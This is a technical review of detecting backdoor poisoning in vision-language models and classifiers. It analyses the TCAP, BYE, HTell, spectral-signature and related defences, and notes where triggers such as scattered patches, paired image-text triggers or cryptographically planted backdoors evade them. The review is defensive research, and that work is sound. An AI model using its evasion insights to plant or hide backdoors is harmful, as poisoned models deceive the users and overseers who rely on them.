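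### Two opposite shifts

On poisoned samples, a few heads in the deeper layers divide their attention very differently than on clean ones. Liu and colleagues call this attention allocation divergence and report two opposite forms of it. For example, a head might normally give 55% of its attention to the instructions, 30% to the image and 15% to the question. In one form, attention shifts from the instructions to the image, and the shares might become 15%, 75% and 10%. In the other, it shifts from the image to the instructions, which might give 85%, 5% and 10%.

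Liu and colleagues plot a head of one type against a head of the other. The clean samples form a dense cluster, and the poisoned ones lie well outside it. These two heads were picked as good examples, so the detection results are better evidence than the plot that such heads exist in other models and for other triggers.

Zhang and colleagues independently found that triggers draw attention from the text to the image, though they measured this in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, whereas TCAP searches the last eight layers. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads can respond unevenly to a trigger in vision transformers, the networks that encode images for most vision-language models. A solid patch drew nearly all heads to the same spot, but with a faint blended picture, some heads attended to almost the whole image while others concentrated on a few places.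 This unevenness supports scoring heads one by one, although their detector is not self-contained because it needs 64 to 128 calibration images.

### What might cause them

Liu and colleagues suggest that backdoor training builds a shortcut in the deep layers, because those layers combine image and text and determine the answer. In their explanation, some heads attend more to the image, which extracts the trigger, and less to the instructions, which bypasses the safety rules there. Other heads no longer need the image, because the vectors passed from layer to layer already carry the trigger's signal. These heads attend more to the instructions, which keeps the output well formed.

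Liu and colleagues measured only the attention shares. They did not disable any heads to see whether the backdoor stopped working, so this division of labour is a conjecture. The part about safety rules also fits their experiments poorly, because the system prompts they list for their datasets contain no safety rules. Those prompts only set the form of the answer, for example by asking for the letter of the correct option. A model that replies "Backdoor Attack!" does break that instruction, so it might still have to attend less to the instruction.

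The shift towards the instructions may come from an attention sink, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first token of any sequence. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink keeps a model from mixing information too much. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats it as a way for a head to do nothing, and other work that finds global information in it. TCAP counts the first token as part of the instructions, so a head that normally attends to the image might show a higher instruction share because it is inactive on a triggered sample. Alternatively, the head might attend to the instruction tokens after the image, which can hold information about the trigger. It would help to distinguish these explanations if attention were reported separately for the first token, the other early instructions and the instruction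 tokens after the image.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran causal tests on text-only models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They copied internal values from a run with the real phrase into a run with a fake one and measured how much this raised the probability of the target language. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Of the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. In these models, at least, the backdoor mostly reused existing heads, and some of the shared heads were in late layers.

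That fits TCAP's observation better than it fits a newly built shortcut. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors looking for abnormal internal activity may miss such backdoors. TCAP can still work on a reused head if the head's attention differs between triggered and clean samples.

Individual heads can strongly affect whether a backdoor works. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) forced individual heads in critical layers of a text-only model to spread their attention evenly, and the attack success rate fell by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. But activity in late layers can also be a by-product of producing the attacker's output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) notes that a feature in a late layer can seem important because it helps produce the final French text, even when changing it does not control the backdoor. TCAP's heads could likewise be responding to the fact that the model is about to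 write "Backdoor Attack!" instead of a letter. The TCAP experiments can't rule this out because every poisoned sample had that same answer. A test in which the attacker's answer was an ordinary "B" would help show whether this is the case.

### Scoring the heads

TCAP first fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect set, with five passes in the published tests, and then runs every sample through it once. After that, it uses only the share of attention given to the instructions. Liu and colleagues reason that the instructions are a stable reference because an attacker can alter only the images and questions.

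Although the instruction tokens are fixed, their share of attention can change because a long question may draw attention away from them. Using only the instruction share also misses shifts between the image and the question. If a trigger moves 20% of a head's attention from the image to the question, the instruction share stays the same and the change in that head goes undetected.

For each head in the last eight layers, TCAP rescales the instruction shares so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. It then fits mixtures of one to five normal curves and chooses among them with Akaike's criterion, which favours a close fit but penalises extra curves. BYE always fits two curves. Extra curves help when the clean samples form several peaks or when there are too few poisoned samples to form a clear one.

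TCAP next divides the chosen curves into a minority group, which may be the poisoned samples, and a majority group. The minority can lie on either side of the majority, so the same procedure handles heads whose instruction share falls and heads whose share rises. A separation score then ranks the heads:

$$SS^{l,h} = \Big(\int \min\big(p_{\text{min}}(x),\,p_{\text{maj}}(x)\big)\,dx + \epsilon\Big)^{-1}$$

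Here $p_{\text{min}}$ and $p_{\text{maj}}$ are the summed curves of the two groups, each weighted by its share of the samples, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The integral is the area where the groups overlap. If 90% of the samples lie around 0.3 and 10% around 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the overlap is about 0.012 and the score is about 82. TCAP keeps the ten heads with the highest scores.

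Because of the weighting, the overlap can never exceed the minority's share of the samples, so a very small minority scores well wherever it lies. A group with 1% of the samples scores at least about 100 even in the middle of the majority, which is higher than the score of the clearly separated 10% group above. Akaike's criterion should reject a curve that adds nothing, but it can easily accept a small extra curve when a head has a long tail. BYE's index doesn't have this bias because it ignores the sizes of the groups.

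### Weighing the votes

Each of the ten heads then votes on every sample, labeling it poisoned if the head's curves give it more than a 0.01% chance of belonging to the minority group. This threshold is so low that a head can wrongly flag many clean samples. TCAP therefore needs a way to separate reliable heads from unreliable ones without knowing which samples are poisoned.

TCAP uses the Dawid-Skene model, a 1979 method for combining judgements from observers with different error rates. The algorithm starts with an initial guess about which samples are poisoned, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each head flags the supposedly poisoned samples and the supposedly clean ones, then uses those rates to revise each sample's probability of being poisoned. It repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. TCAP removes a sample if its final probability exceeds 50%.

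Take three heads, with rates that the algorithm has already estimated, in a dataset with 10% poison:

| Head | Flags, of poisoned samples | Flags, of clean samples | Vote on this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% | Poisoned |
| B | 80% | 10% | Clean |
| C | 60% | 40% | Clean |

A simple majority would keep the sample. Dawid-Skene starts from odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by how much likelier each vote is for a poisoned sample than for a clean one:

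$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.95}{0.01}\times\frac{0.20}{0.90}\times\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 1.56$$

Odds of 1.56 to 1 correspond to a 61% probability that the sample is poisoned, so TCAP removes it. Head A outweighs the other two because it hardly ever flags a clean sample, while a vote from C is weak evidence either way. If all three votes were reversed, a majority vote would classify the sample as poisoned, but the probability of poisoning would be only 6%.

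The multiplication assumes that the heads make their errors independently. Adding an exact copy of head A would raise the probability from 61% to over 99% without adding any evidence. TCAP's ten heads come from the same few layers and measure the same share, so some of them may well be near-copies. The estimated rates also depend on agreement among the heads. If most of the ten react to unusually long questions, for example, the algorithm will rate those heads as reliable and any head that reacts to the trigger as unreliable.

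### How much depends on the settings

Liu and colleagues removed one part of TCAP at a time and tested it against Blend. The table gives F1.

| Version | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.34 | 98.85 | 95.04 |
| Average over each layer's heads, no head selection | 43.02 | 22.31 | 15.33 |
| All layers, no layer filter | 67.21 | 31.94 | 11.02 |
| Always two curves | 65.57 | 48.53 | 54.25 |
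| Plain average of the votes | 51.70 | 63.10 | 63.01 |

With 10% of samples poisoned, flagging every sample would score 18. On Qwen3-VL, the method scored below that without head selection or the layer filter. The sharp drop in score when the heads were averaged is consistent with the claim that only a few of them respond.

The figures for the layer filter are less certain. In a separate test of settings, Liu and colleagues again searched all layers for Blend on LLaVA-NeXT and got an F1 of 89.94, compared with 31.94 in the ablation. The descriptions of the two experiments look the same, though the ablation may have changed something else. If 89.94 is right, the filter matters much less for this attack than the ablation implies, and the 11.02 for Qwen3-VL also needs checking.

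The test of settings covered three triggers on LLaVA-NeXT, again scored by F1:

| Layers searched | Heads kept | BadNet | Blend | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 10 | 0.17 | 95.17 | 77.43 |
| Last 4 | 10 | 98.09 | 91.63 | 79.67 |
| Last 8 (default) | 10 (default) | 99.27 | 98.85 | 89.74 |
| All | 10 | 99.19 | 89.94 | 13.73 |
| Last 8 | 6 | 93.16 | 92.21 | 1.43 |
| Last 8 | 8 | 99.27 | 98.60 | 62.10 |
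| Last 8 | 14 | 99.27 | 94.18 | 77.09 |

The patch is easy to detect as long as the search covers more than the last two layers. Detecting SIG's stripes requires restricting the search to late layers, but this restriction makes no difference for the patch.

With six heads, TCAP almost completely failed on SIG. Precision was 2.65% and recall 0.98%, so it flagged about 230 samples, of which only six were poisoned. Random flagging would have done better. Liu and colleagues explain that so few heads can't represent both kinds of shift. But if the heads were good and there were just too few of them, TCAP should have missed many poisoned samples while still being right about most of those it flagged. The top-ranked heads had evidently separated some other small group, an error the separation score is prone to, and the useful heads ranked lower.

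A defender facing unknown poison could not tell that six heads were too few, because TCAP would still return a list of suspects. Liu and colleagues chose ten heads and eight layers using data they had poisoned themselves. The same defaults worked on all three models, which is somewhat reassuring. TCAP is less sensitive to the voting threshold, and F1 for SIG stayed between 87.79 and 89.74 for thresholds from 0.001% to 1%.

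The poisoning rate matters for SIG, the harder trigger to detect. On LLaVA-NeXT, F1 for the patch trigger stayed above 99 at every rate tested from 5% to 20%. For SIG it was 93.34 at 20%, 96.08 at 15%, 89.74 at 10% and 81.79 at 5%. Precision for SIG at 5% was 81.22%, so nearly one in five flagged samples was clean, though Liu and colleagues describe the false positives as minimal. They tested no rate below 5%, although some attacks work at much lower rates.

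### Triggers in the wording

TCAP needs no changes to look for triggers in the question. If a phrase draws some of a head's attention away from the instructions, the instruction share falls just as it would for a trigger in the image.

When the trigger was "Hello!" placed before ScienceQA questions, detection F1 was 100 and ASR after retraining was 0% on all three models. The other test used HiddenKiller, the sentence-structure trigger, on PhD, a set of yes-or-no questions about what an image shows. F1 was 99.94 on Qwen3-VL, 92.95 on LLaVA-NeXT and 87.57 on InternVL2.5, and ASR after retraining was 0%, 6.77% and 23.93%, respectively.

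The result for InternVL2.5 is unsurprising. If precision and recall were about equal, the filter missed around 125 of the 1,000 poisoned samples, leaving roughly 1.4% poison in the remaining data. In *BackdoorVLM*, about 1% was enough for a text trigger to work every time. The retraining may also have contributed. In Liu and colleagues' pseudocode as written, retraining starts from the backdoored weights rather than the original ones, and InternVL2.5 had the lowest learning rate of the three models.

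A later comparison is much less favourable to TCAP. In *Beyond Static Cues*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested it against their own detector, EVO-Detect. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, after filtering with TCAP and retraining.

| Trigger | Model | Liu and colleagues | Huang, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | InternVL2.5 | 0.00 | 19.3 |
| Fixed phrase | Qwen3-VL | 0.00 | 21.4 |
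| Sentence structure | InternVL2.5 | 23.93 | 71.4 |
| Sentence structure | Qwen3-VL | 0.00 | 97.8 |

On Qwen3-VL, TCAP's F1 was 81.0 for the phrase and 4.2 for the sentence structure. Unlike in the original tests, Huang and colleagues put the phrase after the prompt and used ScienceQA for the sentence structure. An unusual construction may stand out more among PhD's uniform yes-or-no questions than among ScienceQA's varied ones. The choice of dataset can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used ScienceQA for Blend on Qwen3-VL, and the remaining ASR was still 56.7% in the new test, compared with 15.62% in the original.

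The new figures also call for caution. They come from researchers who designed a rival method and do not show that their version of TCAP reproduces any of the original results. Many of the accuracies in their tables are ninths or tenths, such as 88.9%, 55.6% and 40.0%, which suggests that some of the test sets were very small. But an F1 of 4.2 is too low to be noise. At the least, TCAP's success against sentence structures does not carry over reliably from one dataset to another. Liu and colleagues report no timings. Huang and colleagues measured between 1.88 and 2.28 seconds per sample for BYE and TCAP, or three to four hours for the ScienceQA training set.

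Huang and colleagues fault TCAP for relying only on the first generated token. Their method, EVO-Detect, tracks attention and output probabilities over the first five tokens and compares them with 64 clean samples and a set of harmless control samples, so it needs reference data. When they limited their attention measure to the first token, F1 fell to zero for both a patch and a text trigger. However, that measure averages over all the heads of the last layer, so the experiment does not test the few selected heads TCAP relies on. TCAP's own ablation had already shown that averaging over heads destroys the signal.

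Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that worked only when the image and the question both contained a trigger. After filtering, the attack still succeeded 84.6% of the time on Qwen3-VL and 68.8% on InternVL2.5. The filter may have missed these samples because the paired triggers mainly move attention between the image and the question, which would barely change the instructions' share. Huang and colleagues did not publish the attention shares, so this explanation remains untested.

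## Separating poisoned from clean samples without a clean example

A defender with 200 clean images can measure how a model's attention behaves on normal inputs. BYE and TCAP work without such images, so they estimate normal attention from the suspect set itself. This works only if the set is large, its scores form two groups, the poisoned group stands out by its size or position, and different attacks shift the score in the same direction.

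### What the suspect set must look like

The set must be large because a few poisoned samples don't form a visible group. If 2% of a source is poisoned, a random batch of 100 samples contains two triggered ones on average, which is too few to fit a curve to, and 13% of such batches contain none.

The scores must also form one group for clean samples and one for poisoned samples, because BYE always fits two curves. If a training set mixes maps, diagrams and photographs, the clean samples may form several groups, and one curve may then cover both poisoned samples and some clean ones. TCAP did much worse when Liu and colleagues limited it to two curves.

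Even a perfect split doesn't show which group is poisoned. TCAP treats the smaller group as poisoned, so it would delete the clean samples if most of the set were poisoned. BYE deletes the group with lower entropy, whatever its size, so it can work when most samples are poisoned but not when the trigger raises entropy.

Liu and colleagues found that the blended picture sometimes did raise it. When they ran BYE on LLaVA-NeXT with this trigger, precision was 1.57% and recall 14.31%, which implies that BYE deleted roughly 5,500 of the 5,600 clean samples and kept more than 500 of the poisoned ones. After retraining on the remaining samples, the model answered no clean question correctly and gave the attacker's output for every triggered image. A rule against deleting more than half of a dataset would have prevented this.

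The published tests cover a narrow range of poisoning rates. Rong and colleagues used only 10%, and Liu and colleagues used rates between 5% and 20%.

A mixture of curves is less reliable at low poison rates because it is fitted to the whole set, which is mostly clean. At 1% poison, ScienceQA would have about 62 triggered samples and 6,156 clean ones. If the clean scores had a long tail, fitting the second curve to that tail might improve the overall fit more than fitting it to the triggered samples. The filter would then delete unusual clean samples and keep much of the poison.

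### A set with no poison

Most customers of a fine-tuning service are presumably honest, so a filter would usually run on a dataset with no poison. Neither Rong and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a test on such a dataset. Abad and colleagues conclude from their review that papers on defences say too little about how the defences behave when there is no attack.

A two-group fit splits even clean data, and BYE's only safeguard is its separation index, which must reach 2.0 in at least one layer. To see how close harmless data can come, take entropies that follow a single bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and cut the curve at its middle. The mean of each half lies $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$, from the centre, and each half has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-2/\pi}$, or about $0.60\sigma$. The index is then

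$$\frac{2\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1-2/\pi)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi-2}} \approx 1.87.$$

The standard deviation cancels out, so every bell curve gives 1.87, just under the threshold, even though it contains only one group.

K-means would make this same cut. BYE's mixture allows its two curves to overlap, so on a perfect bell curve they would tend to move toward each other and the index would usually be lower. But real entropies need not follow a bell curve. If they were spread evenly over a range, the same cut would give an index of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45. If half of a clean set were photographs with a mean entropy of 5.6 and the other half were maps with a mean of 4.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.25, the index would be about 2.26. The mixture would identify these two groups correctly, and BYE would delete most of the maps.

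BYE also checks every layer and needs only one to pass, so a clean set has many chances to look suspicious. If no layer passes, a provider might take that as a sign that the set is clean, but Rong and colleagues do not propose this, and their tests do not show how often such a set would be clean.

TCAP has no minimum score for heads, so it keeps ten even if all of them separate the samples poorly. On clean data, it may fit a single curve to a head, which leaves no minority group to flag. It may instead fit extra curves to small irregularities. If each head then flags different samples, the combined vote should clear most of them, but if all ten respond to the same harmless feature, TCAP may delete the samples that have it.

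A provider could also check the flagged samples' answers, which neither method does. If an attacker always uses the same output, the flagged samples should mostly share one answer. Clean samples flagged by mistake should have the usual mix of A, B, C and D. This check would not help against an attack whose output varies.

### Labels hidden in the settings

Rong and colleagues justify BYE's threshold of 2.0 partly by arguing that the gap between the two means should exceed their combined standard deviation, but by their formula any index above 1.0 meets that condition. They support 2.0 specifically with F1 scores, which require labelled poisoned samples, so the choice of BYE's main setting relied on labels even though the method runs without them.

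The threshold made little difference on the poisoned data tested, but it could matter much more on a clean set. A threshold of 1.5 would accept the divided bell curve, while 2.0 would reject it. Tests on poisoned data can't show how much the threshold matters on clean data, because there is always poison to find. Abad and colleagues identify bias in the choice of settings as a wider problem in research on defences. A defender who has no labelled poison can't repeat the tuning for a new model.

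### Outliers in a model's internal representations

Researchers looked for poisoned samples without clean data well before they used attention to find them. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use the vector that a classifier computes for each image in one of its last layers. Both examine one label at a time. If an attacker puts a red square on pictures of horses and labels them "dog", the images labelled "dog" include both real dogs and marked horses, and the two groups' vectors may differ.

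Spectral signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors for a label vary most. It then scores each image by how far its vector $r_i$ lies from the average $\bar{r}$ in that direction:

$$s_i = \big((r_i-\bar{r})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the images with the highest scores. Activation clustering instead divides the vectors into two clusters, typically with K-means, and treats one as suspect, for example the smaller one. Like BYE, it also finds two clusters in clean data.

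Both methods assume that poisoned and clean samples are separable in the model's internal representation. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, tested them on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy on triggered test images after filtering and retraining. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% before filtering, so a complete defence would bring the figures in the table close to that.

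| Labels of poisoned images | Poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, setting 1 | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 |
| Wrong, setting 2 | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Wrong, setting 3 | 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 |
| Wrong, setting 4 | 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Correct, setting 5 | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| Correct, setting 6 | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 |
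| Correct, setting 7 | 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Correct, setting 8 | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 |

Activation clustering made almost no difference when the labels were wrong. Spectral signatures helped when 1.5% of the training set was poisoned but hardly at all at 5%, possibly because 5% of the training set is a large share of a single class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 2,500 poisoned images (5%) would make up about a third of the images with the attacker's label. A group that large shifts the average and is no longer much of an outlier.

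The vectors of poisoned and clean samples may also overlap. The model has learned to classify both a real dog and a marked horse as "dog", so their representations may be quite similar by the last layers. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about these defences can design the poison to avoid separation. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* also notes that poisoned samples can fall within the normal range of clean data. It adds a benign model to help split the data, so it also relies on outside help.

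### Finding clean samples in the poisoned set

A defender who can't identify every poisoned sample may still find some that are very probably clean. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes several earlier defences as ways of splitting a training set into a clean pool and a polluted pool during training. Its own method needed some trusted clean samples, though fewer than earlier work usually assumed. Later papers call such a starting set a clean seed.

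Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, present BSD, a method that needs no initial set of clean samples. It splits the data in two ways. One uses the meaning of each image and draws on open-set recognition, the task of telling whether an input belongs to any known class. The other uses training losses, which show how hard each sample is to learn. BSD therefore assumes that poisoned samples differ from clean ones in meaning or difficulty. It also uses the attacker's target label, which Shen and colleagues consider easier to obtain than clean data.

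In the tests reported in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, BSD beat existing defences by over 20% on average in Defense Effectiveness Rating, a score that rises as the attack success rate falls and drops when accuracy is lost. Using two signals should help when a trigger affects only one of them. But clean images can be difficult too, and the paper treats using difficult clean samples as one of the keys to good performance.

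*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) introduces a way to repair a backdoored classifier using only a small clean subset of the training data. The method computes a loss for every training image with the backdoored model and picks the images with the lowest losses in each class, 2,500 in total. It then uses these images to retrain the last layer and to set upper limits on the network's internal activations, which triggers tend to make abnormally high.

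PAD-FT treats low loss as a sign that a sample is clean, which is surprising because the CLIP-guided defence treats low loss early in training as a sign of poison. However, PAD-FT measures loss with the fully trained model, which may fit both clean and poisoned images well. Low loss can therefore indicate either a clean or a poisoned sample, depending on the stage of training.

Choosing an equal number of images from each class also protects PAD-FT by limiting how much of its subset can be poisoned. With CIFAR-10's ten classes, it takes 250 images from each. If the attacker uses one target label and all 250 images chosen for that label are poisoned, the other 90% of the subset is still clean. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, the same attack would poison at most 1% of the subset. An attack with many target labels would remove this protection.

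At a poisoning rate of 10%, PAD-FT reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from at least 93.8% to between 6.6% and 8.9% for three triggers: a patch, a blended picture and a warp. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fell below 0.5%, but accuracy fell by 10 to 19 points. When Xu, Gu and Sakurai varied the subset from 1,000 to 6,000 images, the attack success rate fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to more poisoned images entering the larger subsets. A defender would need known triggers to find the best size.

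### Random inputs to the last layers

Someone who has only a finished classifier has no training set to split. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, propose HTell, which tests the classification head, the last part of the network. The head turns the internal vector $h$ for an image into a score for each class. If the head is a single linear layer, the score for class $i$ is

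$$z_i = w_i^{\top}h + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and the bias learned for that class. Yu and colleagues assume that planting a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of vectors that the head assigns to the attacker's class. Random vectors should then fall into that region unusually often or produce unusually high scores for that class. In a clean model with ten classes, the responses should be fairly balanced, whereas a backdoored head might assign most of the vectors to one class.

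HTell needs no real images. It first passes images of random noise through the layers before the head to see what range of values the head normally receives. If the values are never negative, it generates random vectors with each component drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it draws the components from a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range. It then feeds the vectors to the head and looks for a class with an abnormal response. The method uses no gradients and takes about 13 milliseconds per model.

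Unlike BYE and TCAP, HTell has been tested on a large set of models that were never attacked. It detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones. That false-alarm rate is low, but still inconvenient for screening a public repository. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about a third of the flagged models would have one.

Results on the benchmark's 21 attack types support the assumption about enlarged regions for image classifiers, but they may not carry over to vision-language models. The output layer of these models covers tens of thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning with LoRA often leaves that layer unchanged, so a backdoor may not be visible there.

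### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. The classical theory of contaminated data can give guarantees because it assumes the clean data follow a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve. Researchers have almost no such description of photographs, so a detector has no general rule for deciding which patterns belong in them.

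To show the problem, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". The altered images look plausible, and a real collection could easily contain cats in hats. In another example, adding a tennis ball to an image could make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" without any change to the training data, because it had already learned that response from the original photographs.

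Suppose two datasets are identical, but an attacker made one by adding hats to images of cats, and the other came from owners who dress up their cats. A detector given only the data must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. More computing power would not help, because the datasets differ only in how they were made.

The argument rules out a detector that works for any trigger in any data, but a detector could still work if its assumptions fit the case at hand. For example, a defender could reject a dataset in which hundreds of science questions have a black square in the picture and "Backdoor Attack!" as the answer, because it is hard to imagine an honest collection like this. That judgment relies on knowledge of what honest data looks like.

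Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ after training on a set that contains $k$ other images with that feature. They measure this output by how strongly the model prefers the label given in the dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

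$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A working backdoor has to be strong at some value of $k$. A model trained on none of the poisoned examples doesn't give triggered images the attacker's label, and a model trained on all of them does, so the output must rise somewhere in between. If a natural feature is stronger than the backdoor, the method may flag that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because an attacker could use such a feature as a more effective trigger.

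Measuring strength takes a lot of computation. For each of the eight settings, 100,000 small models were trained on random parts of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each training image affected the output on every other image. The defence then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, or 20% in one setting. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was between 83.1% and 85.1% in all eight settings, including those where the 2018 methods had failed. An earlier defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better in six settings but reached only 71.3% in setting 8.

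This method also needed one adjustment that relied on knowing which images were poisoned. In setting 2, where 5% of the images were poisoned, a random half of the training set still contained so many triggered images that adding another made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the method ranked poisoned images above clean ones with an AUROC of only 60.9%. Training on random 30% samples instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues could detect the problem and confirm the fix because they had poisoned the images themselves. The method also removes a fixed 10% of the training images, even if none are poisoned.

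A fine-tuning provider may know things that the images do not show, such as who uploaded each sample and when. If all the cats in hats came from one new account, the provider would have a reason to examine them, even though nothing in the images reveals the attack.

Someone who downloads a finished model faces a different theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor so that the model looks exactly like one from honest training. Only someone with a secret key can make the small input changes that activate it. Checking that the trainer followed the prescribed procedure does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can plant one by manipulating the random numbers used in training. HTell's 99% detection rate therefore applies to the kinds of attack in its benchmark and does not show that it can detect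 backdoors planted this way.

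## How detection changes with the location, size, spread and meaning of the trigger

A defender seldom knows which trigger an attacker will use, so a detector that works on only one kind may be of little help. Rong and colleagues claim that BYE can detect triggers that vary "in location, size, or semantics". Their experiments used only patch triggers, and varied the patches' location, texture and number but not their size or meaning.

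The claim appears in a comparison that lists five contrasts with SentiNet. Three are accurate: Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet for convolutional classifiers, it accepts only images, and it needs Grad-CAM, region proposals and clean images. The other two are overstated. One is that SentiNet is limited to fixed spatial triggers, but Chou and colleagues had tested it on adversarial patches in random positions and on two patches at once, and it detected more than 98% of both. The description would have been fair if limited to backdoors, because the backdoor triggers they tested stayed in one place. Liu and colleagues later repeated the description in a similar table.

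BYE looks for attention that has collapsed onto a few visual tokens, which suits local triggers such as patches. The triggers in its tests were also universal, meaning the attacker could add them to any image. This weakens the claim that BYE assumes neither a local nor a universal trigger. BYE has no results on backdoors that respond only to certain images, a type of backdoor that SentiNet, STRIP and Februus had trouble with.

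Rong and colleagues compared BYE with no defence, random deletion and ZIP, but did not run SentiNet, so the table compares the designs of BYE and SentiNet rather than their results. Their formula for SentiNet's saliency takes the largest value at each position across the feature maps, but SentiNet uses Grad-CAM, which weights the maps by their gradients for one class.

### Location, texture and number

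Rong and colleagues tested four triggers on ScienceQA besides the usual black square at the centre of the image. The first was the same square placed at a new random position in each poisoned image, and the second was a fine checkerboard of the same size. The other two used several patches at once, as an attacker might to stop attention from collapsing onto one spot. One was a pair of identical patches placed symmetrically, and the other was a set of patches scattered over fixed points on a grid. Rong and colleagues report that BYE kept ASR low for both multi-patch triggers. The table gives percentages for every trigger except the symmetrical pair, along with sample counts calculated from precision, recall and the 10% poisoning rate.

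| Trigger | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean samples deleted | Poisoned samples missed | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central black square | 98.82 | 94.69 | 96.71 | 7 | 33 | 0.05 |
| Square at random positions | 92.93 | 93.08 | 93.0 | 44 | 43 | 0.19 |
| Central checkerboard | 80.10 | 95.81 | 87.22 | 148 | 26 | 0.04 |
| Scattered patches | 78.81 | 88.56 | 83.40 | 148 | 71 | 1.16 |

For random positions, the paper prints an F1 of 93.56, but its precision and recall give 93.0.

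Moving the square made little difference, as expected from a measure that ignores position. Part of the small drop may come from LLaVA's grid of visual tokens. In a square image, the black square is one and a half cells wide. It touches four cells at the exact centre, but can touch four, six or nine elsewhere. Attention spread evenly over nine cells has an entropy of 2.20, compared with 1.39 for four. Both values are far below the maximum of 6.36, so the two groups should still be easy to separate.

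With the checkerboard trigger, BYE found nearly all the poisoned samples, the highest recall in the table, but it deleted about 20 times as many clean samples as with the plain square, so its precision was much lower. The cutoff between the two groups had evidently moved too far into the clean group, although the reason isn't clear from the scores alone. A customer would lose 2.6% of the clean data, which is a modest loss if the deleted samples are a random selection. If they are mostly questions about small details, the model may get worse at those.

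The scattered patches evaded BYE better than the other triggers in the table, but the attack still succeeded on only about 23 of the 2,017 test images after filtering. If an attacker uses nine patches that touch four cells each, and the model attends evenly to all 36 cells, the entropy is 3.58, compared with 1.39 for a single patch. However, any one patch is enough to predict the attacker's answer, so the model's attention can settle on whichever is easiest to detect.

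A harder test would train the backdoor to respond only when several different patches appear together, using training images that contain only some of the patches and are paired with correct answers. The model's response would then depend on several parts of the image at once. Rong and colleagues describe their scattered patches as a simulated adaptive attack, but they did not make the backdoor depend on the whole set.

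All these results come from one dataset and apparently from one model, LLaVA-1.5. They are weak evidence about newer models such as LLaVA-NeXT, where BYE failed even when the patch stayed in one place.

### Size

Every patch in the BYE experiments was one sixteenth as wide as the image's shorter side. Rong and colleagues chose a relative size so that the patch would be equally noticeable in large and small images, but they did not vary the fraction. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report testing patch size.

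The table uses the entropy formula to give a rough idea of what to expect, assuming a square patch at the centre of a square image and LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid. The last column gives the entropy if all the attention on the image is spread evenly over the cells the patch touches.

| Width of patch, as a share of the image's | Share of image area | Cells touched | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.4% | 4 | 1.39 |
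| 1/8 | 1.6% | 16 | 2.77 |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | 36 | 3.58 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 144 | 4.97 |
| Whole image | 100% | 576 | 6.36 |

For comparison, Rong and colleagues tried a fixed cut-off of 4.5. A patch half as wide as the image could exceed it even if the model ignored the rest of the image. BYE might therefore start to miss patches at some width between a quarter and a half of the image's, depending on how concentrated attention normally is for that dataset.

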